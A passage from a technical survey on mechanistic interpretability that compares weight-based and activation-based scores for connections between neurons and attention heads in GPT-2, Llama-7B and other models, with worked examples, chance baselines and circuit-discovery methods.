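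Rotating the 64 internal dimensions of a head also leaves $\kappa$ unchanged. The forum post *formalizing composition* had called for this kind of independence from the choice of axes. Knittel and Pfister score each attention neuron separately, and those scores depend on the rotation.

### What the cosine leaves out

In the three-neuron example, the cosines of A, B and C with the value neuron's key are 0.82, 0.41 and −0.41. B and C tie by absolute cosine because taking the absolute value removes the sign, which shows whether a neuron helps or hinders.

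The cosine also ignores length. If B wrote $(10, 0, 0)$ instead of $(1, 0, 0)$ with the same activation, it would contribute ten times as much, but its cosine would still be 0.41. There is some reason to ignore length, because the length of a value vector has no fixed meaning on its own. Doubling a ReLU neuron's key vector and bias and halving its value vector doesn't change what the neuron adds to the stream. Multiplying the inner product by the activation solves this problem without discarding length, since the doubled activation cancels the halved value vector.

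### Adding the variance of the activation

Knittel and Pfister start from the contribution score. Write $\hat{a}_s = a_s / \sigma(x)$ for the activation of upstream neuron $s$ after dividing by the normalising denominator. Its contribution to the pre-activation of neuron $n$ is $\hat{a}_s\,(\tilde{k}_n \cdot v_s)$. Only $\hat{a}_s$ changes from text to text. If its average over many texts is $\bar{a}_s$, the contribution differs from its own average by

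$$(\tilde{k}_n \cdot v_s)\,(\hat{a}_s - \bar{a}_s).$$

Squaring this and averaging over texts gives the variance of the contribution, which Knittel and Pfister use as their relevance score:

$$\mathcal{R}_{s \to n} = (\tilde{k}_n \cdot v_s)^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\hat{a}_s).$$

The first factor comes from the weights and differs for every pair of neurons. The second comes from sample text and is the same for every target, so it needs computing only once per upstream neuron. Suppose the activations of A, B and C have standard deviations of 2, 0.1 and 1, with $\sigma$ still set to 1. The scores are then $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$ for A, $1^2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.01$ for B and $(-1)^2 \times 1^2 = 1$ for C:

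| Upstream neuron | Inner product with key | Absolute cosine | Contribution on the earlier text | Standard deviation of activation | Variance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.82 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| B | 1 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| C | −1 | 0.41 | −4 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron A contributes least on the earlier text because its activation there is only 0.5. But its activation varies the most over many texts, and the value neuron's key magnifies that variation.

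Mean ablation replaces $\hat{a}_s$ with its average, and the score $\mathcal{R}_{s \to n}$ equals the average squared change this causes in the target's pre-activation. Knittel and Pfister average the activation before dividing by $\sigma(x)$ when they mask neurons, so this equality is only approximate in their experiments. If the neurons' contributions are uncorrelated, the average squared change from masking several of them is the sum of their scores, so keeping the ten highest-scoring neurons would give the smallest average squared error of any ten.

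Real contributions are often correlated, however, and a ranking of individual neurons doesn't account for this. Two neurons with a score of 1 each, whose contributions always rise and fall together, affect the target as much as one neuron with a score of 4. If their contributions always move in opposite directions by the same amount, the two neurons have no joint effect.

Knittel and Pfister use the variance of the full activation for an upstream gated neuron, because the full activation multiplies the value vector. For a gated target, their main analysis uses only the gate input, so a neuron that affects the target solely through the target's linear term would get a low score.

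### Neurons that are always on and neurons that are rarely on

In the example, neuron B has an activation of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Unless the example text is very unusual, B's activation is close to 3 on every text, so it adds about 3 to the value neuron's pre-activation. B's variance score is almost zero because replacing its activation with the average changes almost nothing. But setting its activation to zero would lower the pre-activation by about 3 and could switch the value neuron off on many texts.

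B acts as part of the value neuron's bias. It affects how much input the value neuron needs from other sources, but it can't explain why the value neuron is active on one text and not on another. A low score is reasonable for explaining such differences, but it would mislead someone who planned to delete low-scoring neurons.

Rarely active neurons are a harder problem for work on facts, because scores that use variance can rank them low. A neuron with an activation of 10 on one text in a thousand and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 0.1. A neuron with an activation of 1 on half of all texts and 0 on the other half has a variance of 0.25, so it ranks higher if the inner products are equal. A query neuron that responds to a single basketball player's name could be decisive whenever the player comes up and still score low on general text. Knittel and Pfister estimate their variances on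 MiniPile, a varied collection of text, which suits mapping connections in general better than finding the neurons behind one fact. Sampling texts about athletes would change the ranking even if the model stayed the same.

Knittel and Pfister ranked upstream neurons by the full score and by each of its two factors, then tested how well the selected neurons alone could predict whether a target was active. In GPT-2 small, large and XL, the size of the inner product worked almost as well as the full score. Adding the variance helped visibly in GPT-2 medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B, especially when they kept few neurons. They suggest that activation variances are more uneven in these two models. Ranking by variance alone, which selects the same upstream neurons for every target, was markedly worse in all five models. The weights therefore supply most of the information about which neurons matter to a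 particular target. Because inner products retain the lengths of value vectors, this result does not show that cosines would work as well.

### How large a cosine chance produces

Whether a cosine of 0.2 is weak depends on the dimension. It would be weak in two or three dimensions, but judging it in a stream of width 768 requires knowing what cosines unrelated vectors produce. Elhage and colleagues estimated this baseline by averaging the composition scores of random matrices, then subtracted it from the measured scores. Wang derives the average exactly.

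Take a key vector of length one and 768 axes at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines between the key and the axes add up to 1. If one rotates the whole set of axes at random, no axis has an advantage, so each squared cosine averages 1/768. In a stream of width $d$, the mean squared cosine is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = \frac{1}{d}.$$

Wang proves that the same mean holds for $\kappa^2$ with matrices of any shape. In GPT-2 small, the cosine between two random directions has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. A cosine of 0.2 is more than five times that, and only about two in a hundred million pairs of random vectors reach it.

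GPT-2 small has 622,854,144 pairs in which one feed-forward neuron comes from an earlier layer than the other. Wang counted how many had at least a given absolute cosine:

| Absolute cosine at least | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | about 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 13.8 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.30 | 0.00000001 | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | practically none | 2,066 |

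The highest cosine is 0.89, and chance cannot account for the 140,927 pairs at 0.2 or above. These make up only about one in 4,400 pairs, or roughly four for each neuron outside the first layer. The remaining pairs follow the chance distribution closely.

The aligned pairs also account for little of the sum of squared cosines. If all pairs were random, that sum would be about 811,000. The counts in the table imply that the pairs at 0.15 or above contribute at most about 30,500, or less than 4% of that. If all upstream neurons had value vectors of equal length and uncorrelated activations with equal variance, most of the variation in a typical neuron's input would come from a great many weak connections. Whether a few connections dominate in practice depends on the lengths and activations, which the cosine does not measure.

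Knittel and Pfister note that most inner products between value vectors and later keys are close to zero, and use this to look for sparse connections. Random vectors in a wide stream would also have mostly small inner products, so this is weak evidence of sparsity on its own. The excess of large values over what random vectors would produce is better evidence that training has aligned particular neurons.

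Wang calls pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 "wires". GPT-2 small has 2,066 of them, and Pythia-6.9B has 1,837 among 133 billion pairs. As a share of all pairs, wires are about 240 times rarer in the larger model. Its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so cosines between random directions have a typical size of only 0.016. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore a much stricter requirement in Pythia-6.9B than in GPT-2 small, which makes a fixed cut-off a poor basis for comparing how connected the two models are.

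### Why unusual weights need not mean communication

A comparison with random rotations can show that training shaped a pair of components, but not that they communicate. In GPT-2 small, 55% of the connections from one head's output to another's keys are at least two standard deviations above chance, and 34% are at least two below it. In a model with random starting weights, each share is about 2%. So 89% of these connections in GPT-2 small are unusual by this standard, including many between heads that probably exchange no useful information.

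One reason is that trained components share directions. Suppose every key and every value vector in a model has 20% of its squared length along one common direction, and the rest points in unrelated directions. The shared part alone gives every pair an absolute cosine of about 0.2. The common direction might carry something useful to all neurons, such as the position in the text, or nothing that distinguishes one text from another. Either way, the cosine would not be evidence of a specific link between two neurons.

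A direction shared by all neurons can't explain the aligned pairs in GPT-2 small, because it would shift the whole distribution, and most of the distribution matches what we'd expect by chance. Smaller groups of neurons that share a direction could still explain many of the pairs. If 100 neurons write to one direction and 1,000 later neurons read from it, they form up to 100,000 aligned pairs. Those pairs may reflect one signal that many neurons use rather than separate connections.

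Lack of space in the stream is another reason. If three keys must fit into two dimensions, as in the superposition example, a neuron that writes to one of them also affects at least one other. The second connection is a by-product. Components can also have aligned weights but never be active on the same text. Wang therefore describes the map as potential connectivity, and leaves the question of which connections a given text uses to methods that measure activations. (The aligned neurons do tend to be active together more than random pairs.)

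Many pairs of attention heads are connected more weakly than chance, in that one head reads from directions the other hardly uses. A pair of neurons can't score significantly below chance, because its score is the squared cosine between two single vectors. The lowest possible score, zero, is only about 0.7 standard deviations below the chance average.

### Selecting exceptional pairs

A map of every head connection at least two standard deviations above chance would include nearly half of all possible head connections in GPT-2 small. Wang instead looks for pairs whose coupling is exceptional among trained pairs of the same kind. To do this, Wang replaces the theoretical distribution with one fitted to the model itself, called an empirical null distribution.

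Wang first sorts the head connections into groups. Each group contains one type of connection at one distance, for instance all connections into keys that span three layers. Distance matters because components in nearby layers share more of the stream's general structure. Within group $g$, the standardised score of connection $e$ is

$$z_e = \frac{\kappa_e - \mathrm{med}_g}{1.4826\;\mathrm{MAD}_g},$$

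where $\mathrm{med}_g$ is the group's median and $\mathrm{MAD}_g$ is the median distance from it. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the scores follow a normal distribution.

Strong connections inflate the mean and standard deviation, which makes them stand out less, so $z_e$ uses medians. For the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the standard deviation is 39, which places the last score only 2 standard deviations above the mean. The median is 3 and the median distance from it is 1, which gives the last score a $z_e$ of about 65. When Wang used means and standard deviations instead, 61% of the selected connections were no longer selected.

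With thousands of candidates, some will look exceptional by luck. GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible connections between heads, and a 5% significance test would select about 1,400 of them even if all came from the fitted distribution. Wang therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false selections. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

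$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05.$$

The procedure then selects the first $k$ candidates. For example, suppose the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.6, and their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so $k = 3$ and the procedure selects the first three candidates.

In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of the 28,512 head connections pass. If the fitted distribution is right, at most about 53 of these should be false selections on average, meaning connections that belong to the ordinary bulk of their group. A true selection is exceptional for its type and distance, but may still be a by-product of shared directions.

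The method also assumes that real connections are rare. If most heads in a group communicated strongly, their high scores would be treated as ordinary, and none might pass the test. Nearly every head reads from the token embeddings, so Wang does not use the empirical null for connections from them.

Wang counts neuron pairs but does not apply the selection procedure to them. Their fitted spread is within 3% of the theoretical one, so the chance distribution could serve as the null. Dividing the expected count by the observed count then estimates the share of pairs that chance explains. At a cosine cut-off of 0.15, chance would account for about 18,000 of the 511,605 observed pairs, or 3.5%. False-discovery control limits this share, so a 5% limit would admit more than half a million neuron pairs, compared with 2,066 above Wang's cut-off of 0.5.

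### Scoring every pair

Counting pairs is cheap because the scores of many pairs come from one matrix multiplication. The 12 layers of GPT-2 small form 66 ordered pairs. Wang's procedure for neurons has four steps:

1. Fold the layer normalisation into the key vectors and subtract the mean from each value vector.
2. Divide every key and value vector by its length.
3. For each pair of layers, multiply the matrix of earlier value vectors by the matrix of later key vectors. This produces a table of $3{,}072^2$, or about 9.4 million, cosines.
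4. Record how many cosines fall into each range, the largest one, and all pairs at 0.5 or above, then discard the table.

Centring the value vectors in the first step doesn't change their inner products with the folded keys, because folding already removes the mean's effect. But centring shortens some of the value vectors, which raises their cosines.

For GPT-2 small, the calculation takes about $4.8 \times 10^{11}$ multiplications. A table for one pair of layers needs 38 megabytes, so memory isn't a problem as long as the tables aren't all kept. Storing every cosine for Pythia-6.9B would take over 500 gigabytes. On one consumer graphics card, computing the full map, which includes heads and embeddings, takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B.

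Scoring connections between heads would be slower if one multiplied their full matrices. In GPT-2 small, these are 768 by 768, but a head has only 64 internal dimensions. Wang rearranges the formula so that the largest multiplication for each pair involves matrices 64 wide. This gives exactly the same result with 1/144 of the computation per pair.

Knittel and Pfister's score requires the same kind of matrix multiplication, without dividing by the lengths, and a pass over sample text to estimate one variance for each upstream neuron. GPT-2 small has about $8 \times 10^8$ pairs when attention neurons are included as sources. Since the variances don't depend on the target, the extra work after the sample pass is one multiplication per pair.

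### Other scores from 2025 and 2026

Some related scores also use only the weights, but they don't measure connections between feed-forward neurons. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* takes cosines between the vectors of a single neuron. It finds outliers in almost every layer, so a layer's median is a poor description of some of its neurons. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares attention heads in GPT-2 small. Wang notes that this comparison ignores how strongly a head uses each of its directions and leaves out feed-forward neurons.

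Another group of scores combines virtual weights with activation statistics. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaced feed-forward layers with learned features and scaled the virtual weights between features by how the features were active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), also at Anthropic, tested whether large virtual weights matter to a model's predictions. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its feed-forward layer with a transcoder. They then wrote out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million in all.

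For the token "IN", the largest virtual weight on the direct path to the logits promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight. It can remain in the model because other paths usually lower the probability of "utions" enough to make it harmless.

Their score for this, effectiveness, estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. If $a$ is the vector of amounts that the weight adds to the logits on a text, and $p$ is the vector of output probabilities, the score is

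$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

The variance is across tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and the average is over texts. If a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5, the variance on that text is 0.25. If a weight adds 5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.001, the variance is only about 0.025, so the larger weight has a tenth of the effect.

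Effectiveness compares the model with and without the weight, while Knittel and Pfister's score compares an activation with its own average. A connection from a neuron that is always on, like B, could therefore have high effectiveness if it changed which tokens were likely. But effectiveness doesn't show whether the change improves the model's predictions. Turner and colleagues measure this with helpfulness, the average increase in the model's loss (its prediction error) when they remove the weight.

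Both useful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range of virtual weight sizes. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights increased the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest weights instead increased the loss far more at every fraction removed. Even so, 47.6% of the weights in a random sample had positive average helpfulness, so interference is not the only reason the map is so dense.

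The experiment shows that a large weight can be useless, which is a reason to check high cosines against activations. It doesn't show what share of the aligned neurons in GPT-2 is interference, because it used one small model whose virtual weights connect tokens and learned features, not neurons in different layers. Effectiveness takes too much computation to be used for checking cosines in large models. Turner and colleagues estimated it over about 537 million tokens, and helpfulness takes still more computation for most kinds of weight.

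The scores compare as follows:

| Score | Measures | Needs | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution score | An upstream neuron's input to a target on one text | A run of the model on that text | How the connection behaves on other texts |
| Coupling coefficient | Alignment between what one component writes and another reads | Weights | Sign, vector lengths, and whether either component is active |
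| Variance score | How much an upstream neuron's contribution varies across texts | Weights and one variance per upstream neuron | Sign, neurons that are always on, many rare neurons, and correlations |
| Effectiveness | Effect of a virtual weight on the output probabilities | Weights and a large sample of text | Whether the effect improves predictions |
| Helpfulness | Increase in loss after removing a virtual weight | A very large sample and, for most weights, extra runs of the model | Opposite effects on different texts, which cancel in the average |

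## From scored connections to a circuit

A contribution score describes a single connection, but many components must work together for Llama-7B to complete "Tim Duncan plays the sport of" with "basketball". A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. To look for one, researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge joins two of them if the earlier one's output can be part of the later one's input.

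In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, each attention head, each whole feed-forward layer and the output. Almost every pair of nodes has an edge, except for heads in the same layer, because all layers share one residual stream. For GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, this gives 410 nodes and about 81,000 edges. The graph is far larger if the nodes are single neurons. Wang counts 4.6 billion pairs of feed-forward neurons in the same model. A circuit keeps a tiny part of such a graph, and methods differ in how they choose that part.

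### Working backwards from the answer

With contribution scores, one can build a circuit in four steps:

1. Choose the targets, such as the value neurons with the highest log-probability scores for the answer.
2. Score the contribution of every earlier component to each target, and keep the highest-scoring ones.
3. Treat these components as new targets, and repeat until the search reaches the embeddings.
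4. Prune the nodes and edges that matter least to the answer.

Without pruning, the graph can grow quickly. If every target keeps ten inputs, 100 value neurons can lead to 1,000 neurons after one step and 10,000 after two, although many targets will share inputs. Ten inputs may also be too few. A feed-forward neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small can receive input from 43,008 earlier neurons, including attention neurons. Knittel and Pfister can still predict a neuron's activation well when they keep 10% of its inputs, which would be about 4,300 for this neuron. They point out that if only 5% of these are active on a given text, just 0.5% of all the earlier neurons contribute. For this neuron, that is about 215 inputs, still many more than ten.

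Pruning can break a route that runs through several weak edges. Suppose a value neuron has a log-probability score of 6 and an activation of 4, of which neuron P supplies 3 and neuron Q supplies 1. P gets three-quarters of its own activation from a token's embedding and the rest from neuron R, while Q gets all of its activation from R. Dividing the score in proportion at each step gives these credits:

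| Edge | Credit |
|---|---|
| P to value neuron | 4.5 |
| Q to value neuron | 1.5 |
| Embedding to P | 3.375 |
| R to P | 1.125 |
| R to Q | 1.5 |

Keeping only edges with a credit of at least 2 removes both of R's edges, although together they carry 2.625, or 44% of the value neuron's score. Adding up each node's credit before pruning would keep R but still remove Q, even though more than half of R's credit passes through Q.

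### Direct and total effects

A neuron's direct effect on a later neuron travels through the residual stream alone. Its total effect also includes every route through the components in between, and the two effects can have opposite signs. Take three ReLU neurons in successive layers, with a stream of width two and no normalisation:

| Neuron | Key | Value | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | (1, 0) | 2 |
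| Y | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 2 |
| Z | (−1, 1) | – | 4 |

X contributes −2 to the pre-activation of Z, so its pairwise score suggests that it inhibits Z. But X also activates Y, which contributes +6 to the pre-activation of Z. Without X, the activations of Y and Z would both be 0. The total effect of X on Z is therefore +4.

A backward search finds the route through Y if it keeps Y and then scores Y's inputs. There are too many possible routes to check each one separately. A route from a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 small to one in the last has ten layers in between, and it can skip each layer or pass through one of that layer's 3,072 feed-forward neurons. This gives $3{,}073^{10}$, or roughly $10^{35}$, routes before counting any attention heads.

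Knittel and Pfister's tests of individual neurons also cover only direct effects. They replace some of the contributions that enter one target neuron with averages and leave the activations of all other neurons unchanged. Their map shows which earlier outputs directly affect a neuron, but removing a neuron missing from the map could still affect the target through other neurons.

In their arithmetic study of Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou found a chain of value neurons for "3+5=" that serves as a small example. The neuron in layer 19 has four routes to the answer: directly, through the neuron in layer 25, through the one in layer 28, and through both.

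The inner products used to score these links measure direct effects. The study's experiments on other sums measured total effects, because disabling one important neuron could change the others directly or indirectly.

### The flow behind six kinds of answer

In earlier work on factual questions, Yu and Ananiadou traced six kinds of answers back through GPT-2 large and Llama-7B. They ranked the layers by how strongly their outputs matched the keys of each sentence's value neurons.

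They describe the result as a flow in three stages. Feed-forward neurons in shallow and middle layers activate attention neurons in fairly deep layers, which then activate deep feed-forward value neurons. The table shows the three highest-ranked layers for each role in Llama-7B. A stands for an attention layer and F for a feed-forward layer, counting from 0 to 31:

| Kind of answer | Activate attention value neurons | Activate feed-forward value neurons | Contribute most to the answer |
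|---|---|---|---|
| Language | F20, F19, A16 | F21, A16, A19 | A23, A21, F21 |
| Capital | F20, F24, F22 | A18, A16, F23 | A23, F21, F22 |
| Country | F18, F21, F19 | A16, A18, A21 | A23, A21, A25 |
| Colour | F15, F18, F20 | F20, F21, A15 | F29, A20, F22 |
| Number | F24, F17, F19 | F19, F21, F22 | F31, F26, F29 |
| Month | F14, A16, F19 | A16, A19, F18 | A21, A19, F19 |

The three-stage description fits capitals, countries and months best. For colours and numbers, the main input to the feed-forward value neurons comes from other feed-forward layers, and the same is true in GPT-2 large. The arithmetic example, in which value neurons activate one another, is consistent with this.

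"Shallow" also describes Llama-7B poorly. For each of six kinds of answer, Yu and Ananiadou list ten layers that activate attention value neurons, and only one of these 60 entries is below layer 12. In GPT-2 large, feed-forward layers 0, 1 and 2 appear in all six lists, and layer 0 is always first. Yu and Ananiadou leave this difference to future research.

Counting individual neurons gives the earlier layers a larger role than ranking whole layers does. In both models, Yu and Ananiadou compared the 1,000 strongest query neurons in the feed-forward layers with the 1,000 strongest value neurons. The large majority of the query neurons were not also value neurons, and the number of these query-only neurons began to fall only at about 60% of the model's depth, around layer 19 in Llama-7B. A layer can contain strong query neurons and still have a small total, because its other neurons may push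 the target the opposite way. This could explain why the layer rankings and the neuron counts differ.

Some attention layers both promote the answer directly and activate feed-forward value neurons, so a score for direct contributions alone understates their importance. For languages, capitals and countries, Yu and Ananiadou name layers 16, 18, 19 and 21 in Llama-7B and layers 19, 22 and 26 in GPT-2 large, although Llama's layer 19 is not among the ten most important value layers for capitals.

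Attention layer 23 of Llama-7B, the top value layer for all three kinds of answer, contains a neuron with "German", "Greek" and "Dutch" among its top tokens. Yet the layer is not among the ten main inputs to the feed-forward value neurons for any of the three kinds. A likely reason is that it comes after feed-forward layers 21 and 22, which are among the main value layers, so it cannot activate their neurons.

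In a circuit for a whole kind of answer, the value neurons at the end would vary less from sentence to sentence than the query neurons at the beginning. Yu and Ananiadou counted the neurons that ranked in the top 300 for more than half of the sentences with the same kind of answer. For languages in Llama-7B, they found 13 such value neurons but only one such query neuron. For months, they found 95 and 44. On average across the six kinds, 14.1% of the top value neurons were shared in this way, compared with 5.2% of the top query neurons. A detailed circuit for one sentence may therefore be a poor guide to how the model begins to process another.

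### Near and distant layers

Knittel and Pfister looked for layer patterns that don't depend on a particular answer. For each target feed-forward neuron, they kept the 15% of earlier neurons with the highest variance scores and recorded which layers these came from. A disproportionate share usually came from the layers just before the target neuron. If the layer made no difference, they would have kept about 15% of the neurons in every earlier layer.

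Some layers are also hubs that supply inputs to many later layers. In the GPT-2 models, layers in the upper half tend to be hubs, while lower layers mostly affect their neighbours. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, feed-forward neurons rely more on attention layers, especially in the early and middle parts of the model.

The first feed-forward layer depends mainly on the embeddings. Knittel and Pfister could still predict its activations well from the embeddings and only 1% of the other inputs. In GPT-2 small, those other inputs are the first layer's 768 attention neurons, so 1% is about eight neurons. In GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-0.5B, later feed-forward layers also take almost nothing from the first attention layer. If GPT-2 large follows the same pattern, its feed-forward layer 0 may work like a second token embedding, which would help explain its high rank in Yu and Ananiadou's lists.

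Wang's map of GPT-2 small is partly consistent with Knittel and Pfister's findings, because the heads in layer 0 align less than chance with the feed-forward neurons of that layer. However, neurons align with the token embeddings much more in later layers. In layer 0, the share of neurons aligned well above chance exceeds the share well below it by only 8 percentage points, compared with 88 in layer 11. This doesn't contradict Knittel and Pfister, because the stream contains little besides the embeddings when the first feed-forward layer reads it, so even poorly aligned neurons depend on them. By layer 11, thousands of other neurons have written to the stream, and a neuron can align closely with the embeddings while getting most of its input from other sources.

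A larger apparent conflict concerns distance. Wang concludes that attention heads communicate over long ranges. Of the 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small where one comes from an earlier layer, 717 have at least one connection that passes the selection procedure:

| Layers between writer and reader | Possible pairs | Linked pairs | Share linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4,320 | 267 | 6.2% |
| 4 to 6 | 3,024 | 193 | 6.4% |
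| 7 to 11 | 2,160 | 257 | 11.9% |

Distant pairs are about twice as likely to have a link, but their links aren't necessarily stronger, because Wang compares each connection only with others of the same type at the same distance. Suppose connections between neighbouring layers have a median coupling of 0.20 and a spread of 0.05, while distant ones have a median of 0.05 and a spread of 0.01. A neighbouring pair at 0.25 is then one spread above its median and fails the test, whereas a distant pair at 0.10 is five spreads above its median and passes, despite its weaker coupling. The procedure removes any general tendency for nearby layers to be more strongly connected, such as the one Knittel and Pfister found.

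When Wang instead compares all pairs with random directions, a more local pattern appears. The heads in layers 2 to 6 align most often with heads in the next one to three layers. Some long connections remain, such as those from layer 0 to layers 10 and 11.

The best-known circuit on the map, which is also short, involves induction heads. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Wang identified the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 small, all in layers 5 to 7. The same layer 4 head has the strongest connection into the keys of all five. The feed-forward neurons that align best with these heads are also concentrated in layer 4, which holds between 76 and 142 of the top 200 neurons for each head. An even spread over the earlier layers would put only 29 to 40 there.

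The two studies also cover different connections. Knittel and Pfister score the inputs to feed-forward neurons, while Wang's links connect attention heads, so feed-forward neurons could depend mostly on nearby layers even if some pairs of distant heads have unusually well-aligned weights.

Researchers can also use Wang's links to find candidate circuits without starting from an answer. Wang used an algorithm that groups heads with more links to each other than expected from their total number of links. It found five communities, each spanning at least eight of the 12 layers. One community of 30 heads contains all five induction heads. Wang compares this approach with that of a 2026 study by Xu, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, which groups heads that are active together.

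### Finding a circuit by removing edges

Yao and colleagues score edges by removing them and running the model again. For the correct answer $o$, the score of edge $e$ is

$$S(e) = \log p(o) - \log p_{-e}(o),$$

where $p_{-e}(o)$ is the answer's probability without that edge. Removing an edge sets the earlier component's contribution to zero in the input of one later component, while all other components still receive it. The change then affects everything after that component. The score therefore covers all the consequences of breaking one direct connection. If it is below a chosen threshold, Yao and colleagues delete the edge and go on to the next.

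They describe the circuit for "The official language of France is French" in GPT-2 medium. Two heads in layer 14 are important for this prompt:

- Head 13 attends to the words that express the relation, and its output promotes tokens such as "language".
- Head 7 moves information from "France" to the last position of the prompt.

Both heads and head 0 of layer 15 have edges to feed-forward layer 17. After layer 17, "French" is the top token in the stream, and heads in layers 18 and 20 raise its probability further. Tracing back from head 7 leads mainly to a head in layer 7 whose top tokens include other languages, such as "Arabic". Yao and colleagues suggest that this earlier head may trigger head 7, but they have not confirmed this.

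The output of head 7 already promotes "French" before it reaches feed-forward layer 17, and the head also has an edge straight to the model's output. The probability of "France" at the last position is close to zero throughout these layers, so Yao and colleagues think that the head extracts the answer from the subject's position instead of copying the country's name. If so, layer 17 strengthens an answer it receives rather than turning "France" into "French", and the model must retrieve the fact earlier in the circuit.

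The circuit for the relation between countries and their languages has 329 edges. Across 14 relations, the circuits range from 92 edges for people's native languages to 573 for antonyms of adjectives. Yao and colleagues describe these circuits as less than 10% of the full graph. If the full graph is counted as having 81,000 edges, each circuit is less than 1% of it.

Comparing circuits before and after an edit can show how the edit works. In one example, Yao and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 medium answer "Intel". After the edit, a head in layer 15 extracted "Intel" from the subject's position, where it had previously copied "controller". When they fine-tuned layer 0 instead, that layer promoted "Intel" directly. After either edit, the model also answered "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server. They take this as support for the view that edits add a signal to the circuit without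 necessarily changing what the model has stored.

Circuits can also help explain wrong answers. For the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" gain support in the early layers. An attention head in layer 15 then moves "Malaysian" to the last position, and later layers don't fully correct the mistake.

The deletion procedure favors edges that raise the answer's probability. An edge that lowers that probability has a negative score, so the procedure deletes it along with the edges that have no effect. Without the negative-scoring edges, the resulting circuit can predict the answer better than the full model.

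The result can also depend on the order in which the procedure tests the edges. Suppose two heads each supply enough information to produce the answer. Removing the first head's edge changes nothing while the second head's edge is intact, so the procedure deletes it. The second head's edge is now essential, so it stays. If the procedure had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the first head's edge instead. Wang cites *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) among the work documenting that a task can have more than one circuit.

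### Edges from gradients

Testing each edge separately takes a run of the model per edge, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slow. For billions of pairs of neurons, it would be impossible. Derivatives give an estimate for many edges at once. If $M$ is the output of interest, such as the log probability of the answer, one can score the edge from $s$ to $t$ by

$$E_{s \to t} = C_{s \to t}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_t}.$$

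The contribution score $C_{s \to t}$ measures how much $s$ adds to the pre-activation $z_t$. The derivative measures how much $M$ changes per unit change in $z_t$, through all paths from $t$ to $M$.

In the example with neurons X, Y and Z, let $M$ be the activation of Z. The edge from X to Y scores 2 × 3 = 6, and the edge from X to Z scores −2 × 1 = −2. These scores sum to 4, the total effect of X. A single backward pass computes all the derivatives without listing the routes.

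The match is exact here because the activations fall linearly to zero as X is removed. In real models, the scores are approximate because activation functions are curved and attention weights change. The worst errors involve neurons that are off. A ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation has a derivative of zero, so every edge into it scores zero, including edges from the neurons that keep it off.

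RelP, the gradient method that Arora and colleagues use, reduces some of these errors by holding parts of the calculation constant. Their circuit of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement is hard to compare in size with the 329 edges that Yao and colleagues found for countries and languages, because a circuit can look small either when few neurons matter or when each node contains many neurons. A single feed-forward node in GPT-2 medium stands for 4,096 neurons, so an edge between two such nodes covers almost 17 million pairs of neurons.

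Attribution graphs, as in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoder features as nodes. For a feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, and a later feature $t$ with encoder vector $e_t$, the edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(e_t \cdot J d_s).$$

The matrix $J$ describes how a vector written at the position of $s$ reaches the position of $t$ through the residual stream and the attention heads. It is computed with the attention weights and normalising denominators fixed at their values for that prompt. If no attention head is involved, the formula reduces to the contribution score for features.

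Suppose a feature writes $(1, 0)$ with an activation of 3, and a feature at a later position reads $(0, 1)$. The inner product of these two vectors is 0. But if an attention head turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 2)$ and has an attention weight of 0.5 between the two positions, then $J d_s = (0, 1)$ and the edge has a strength of 3. An edge can include routes through attention heads, while routes through other features appear as separate edges. Like the contribution score, the graph takes the attention weights as given.

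An attribution graph covers only one prompt, unlike Wang's map. Wang suggests combining the two by adding learned features to the map, with encoder vectors as readers and decoder vectors as writers. The combined map would show the possible connections between features without requiring a prompt, but Wang has not yet built it.

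## How connection scores are tested

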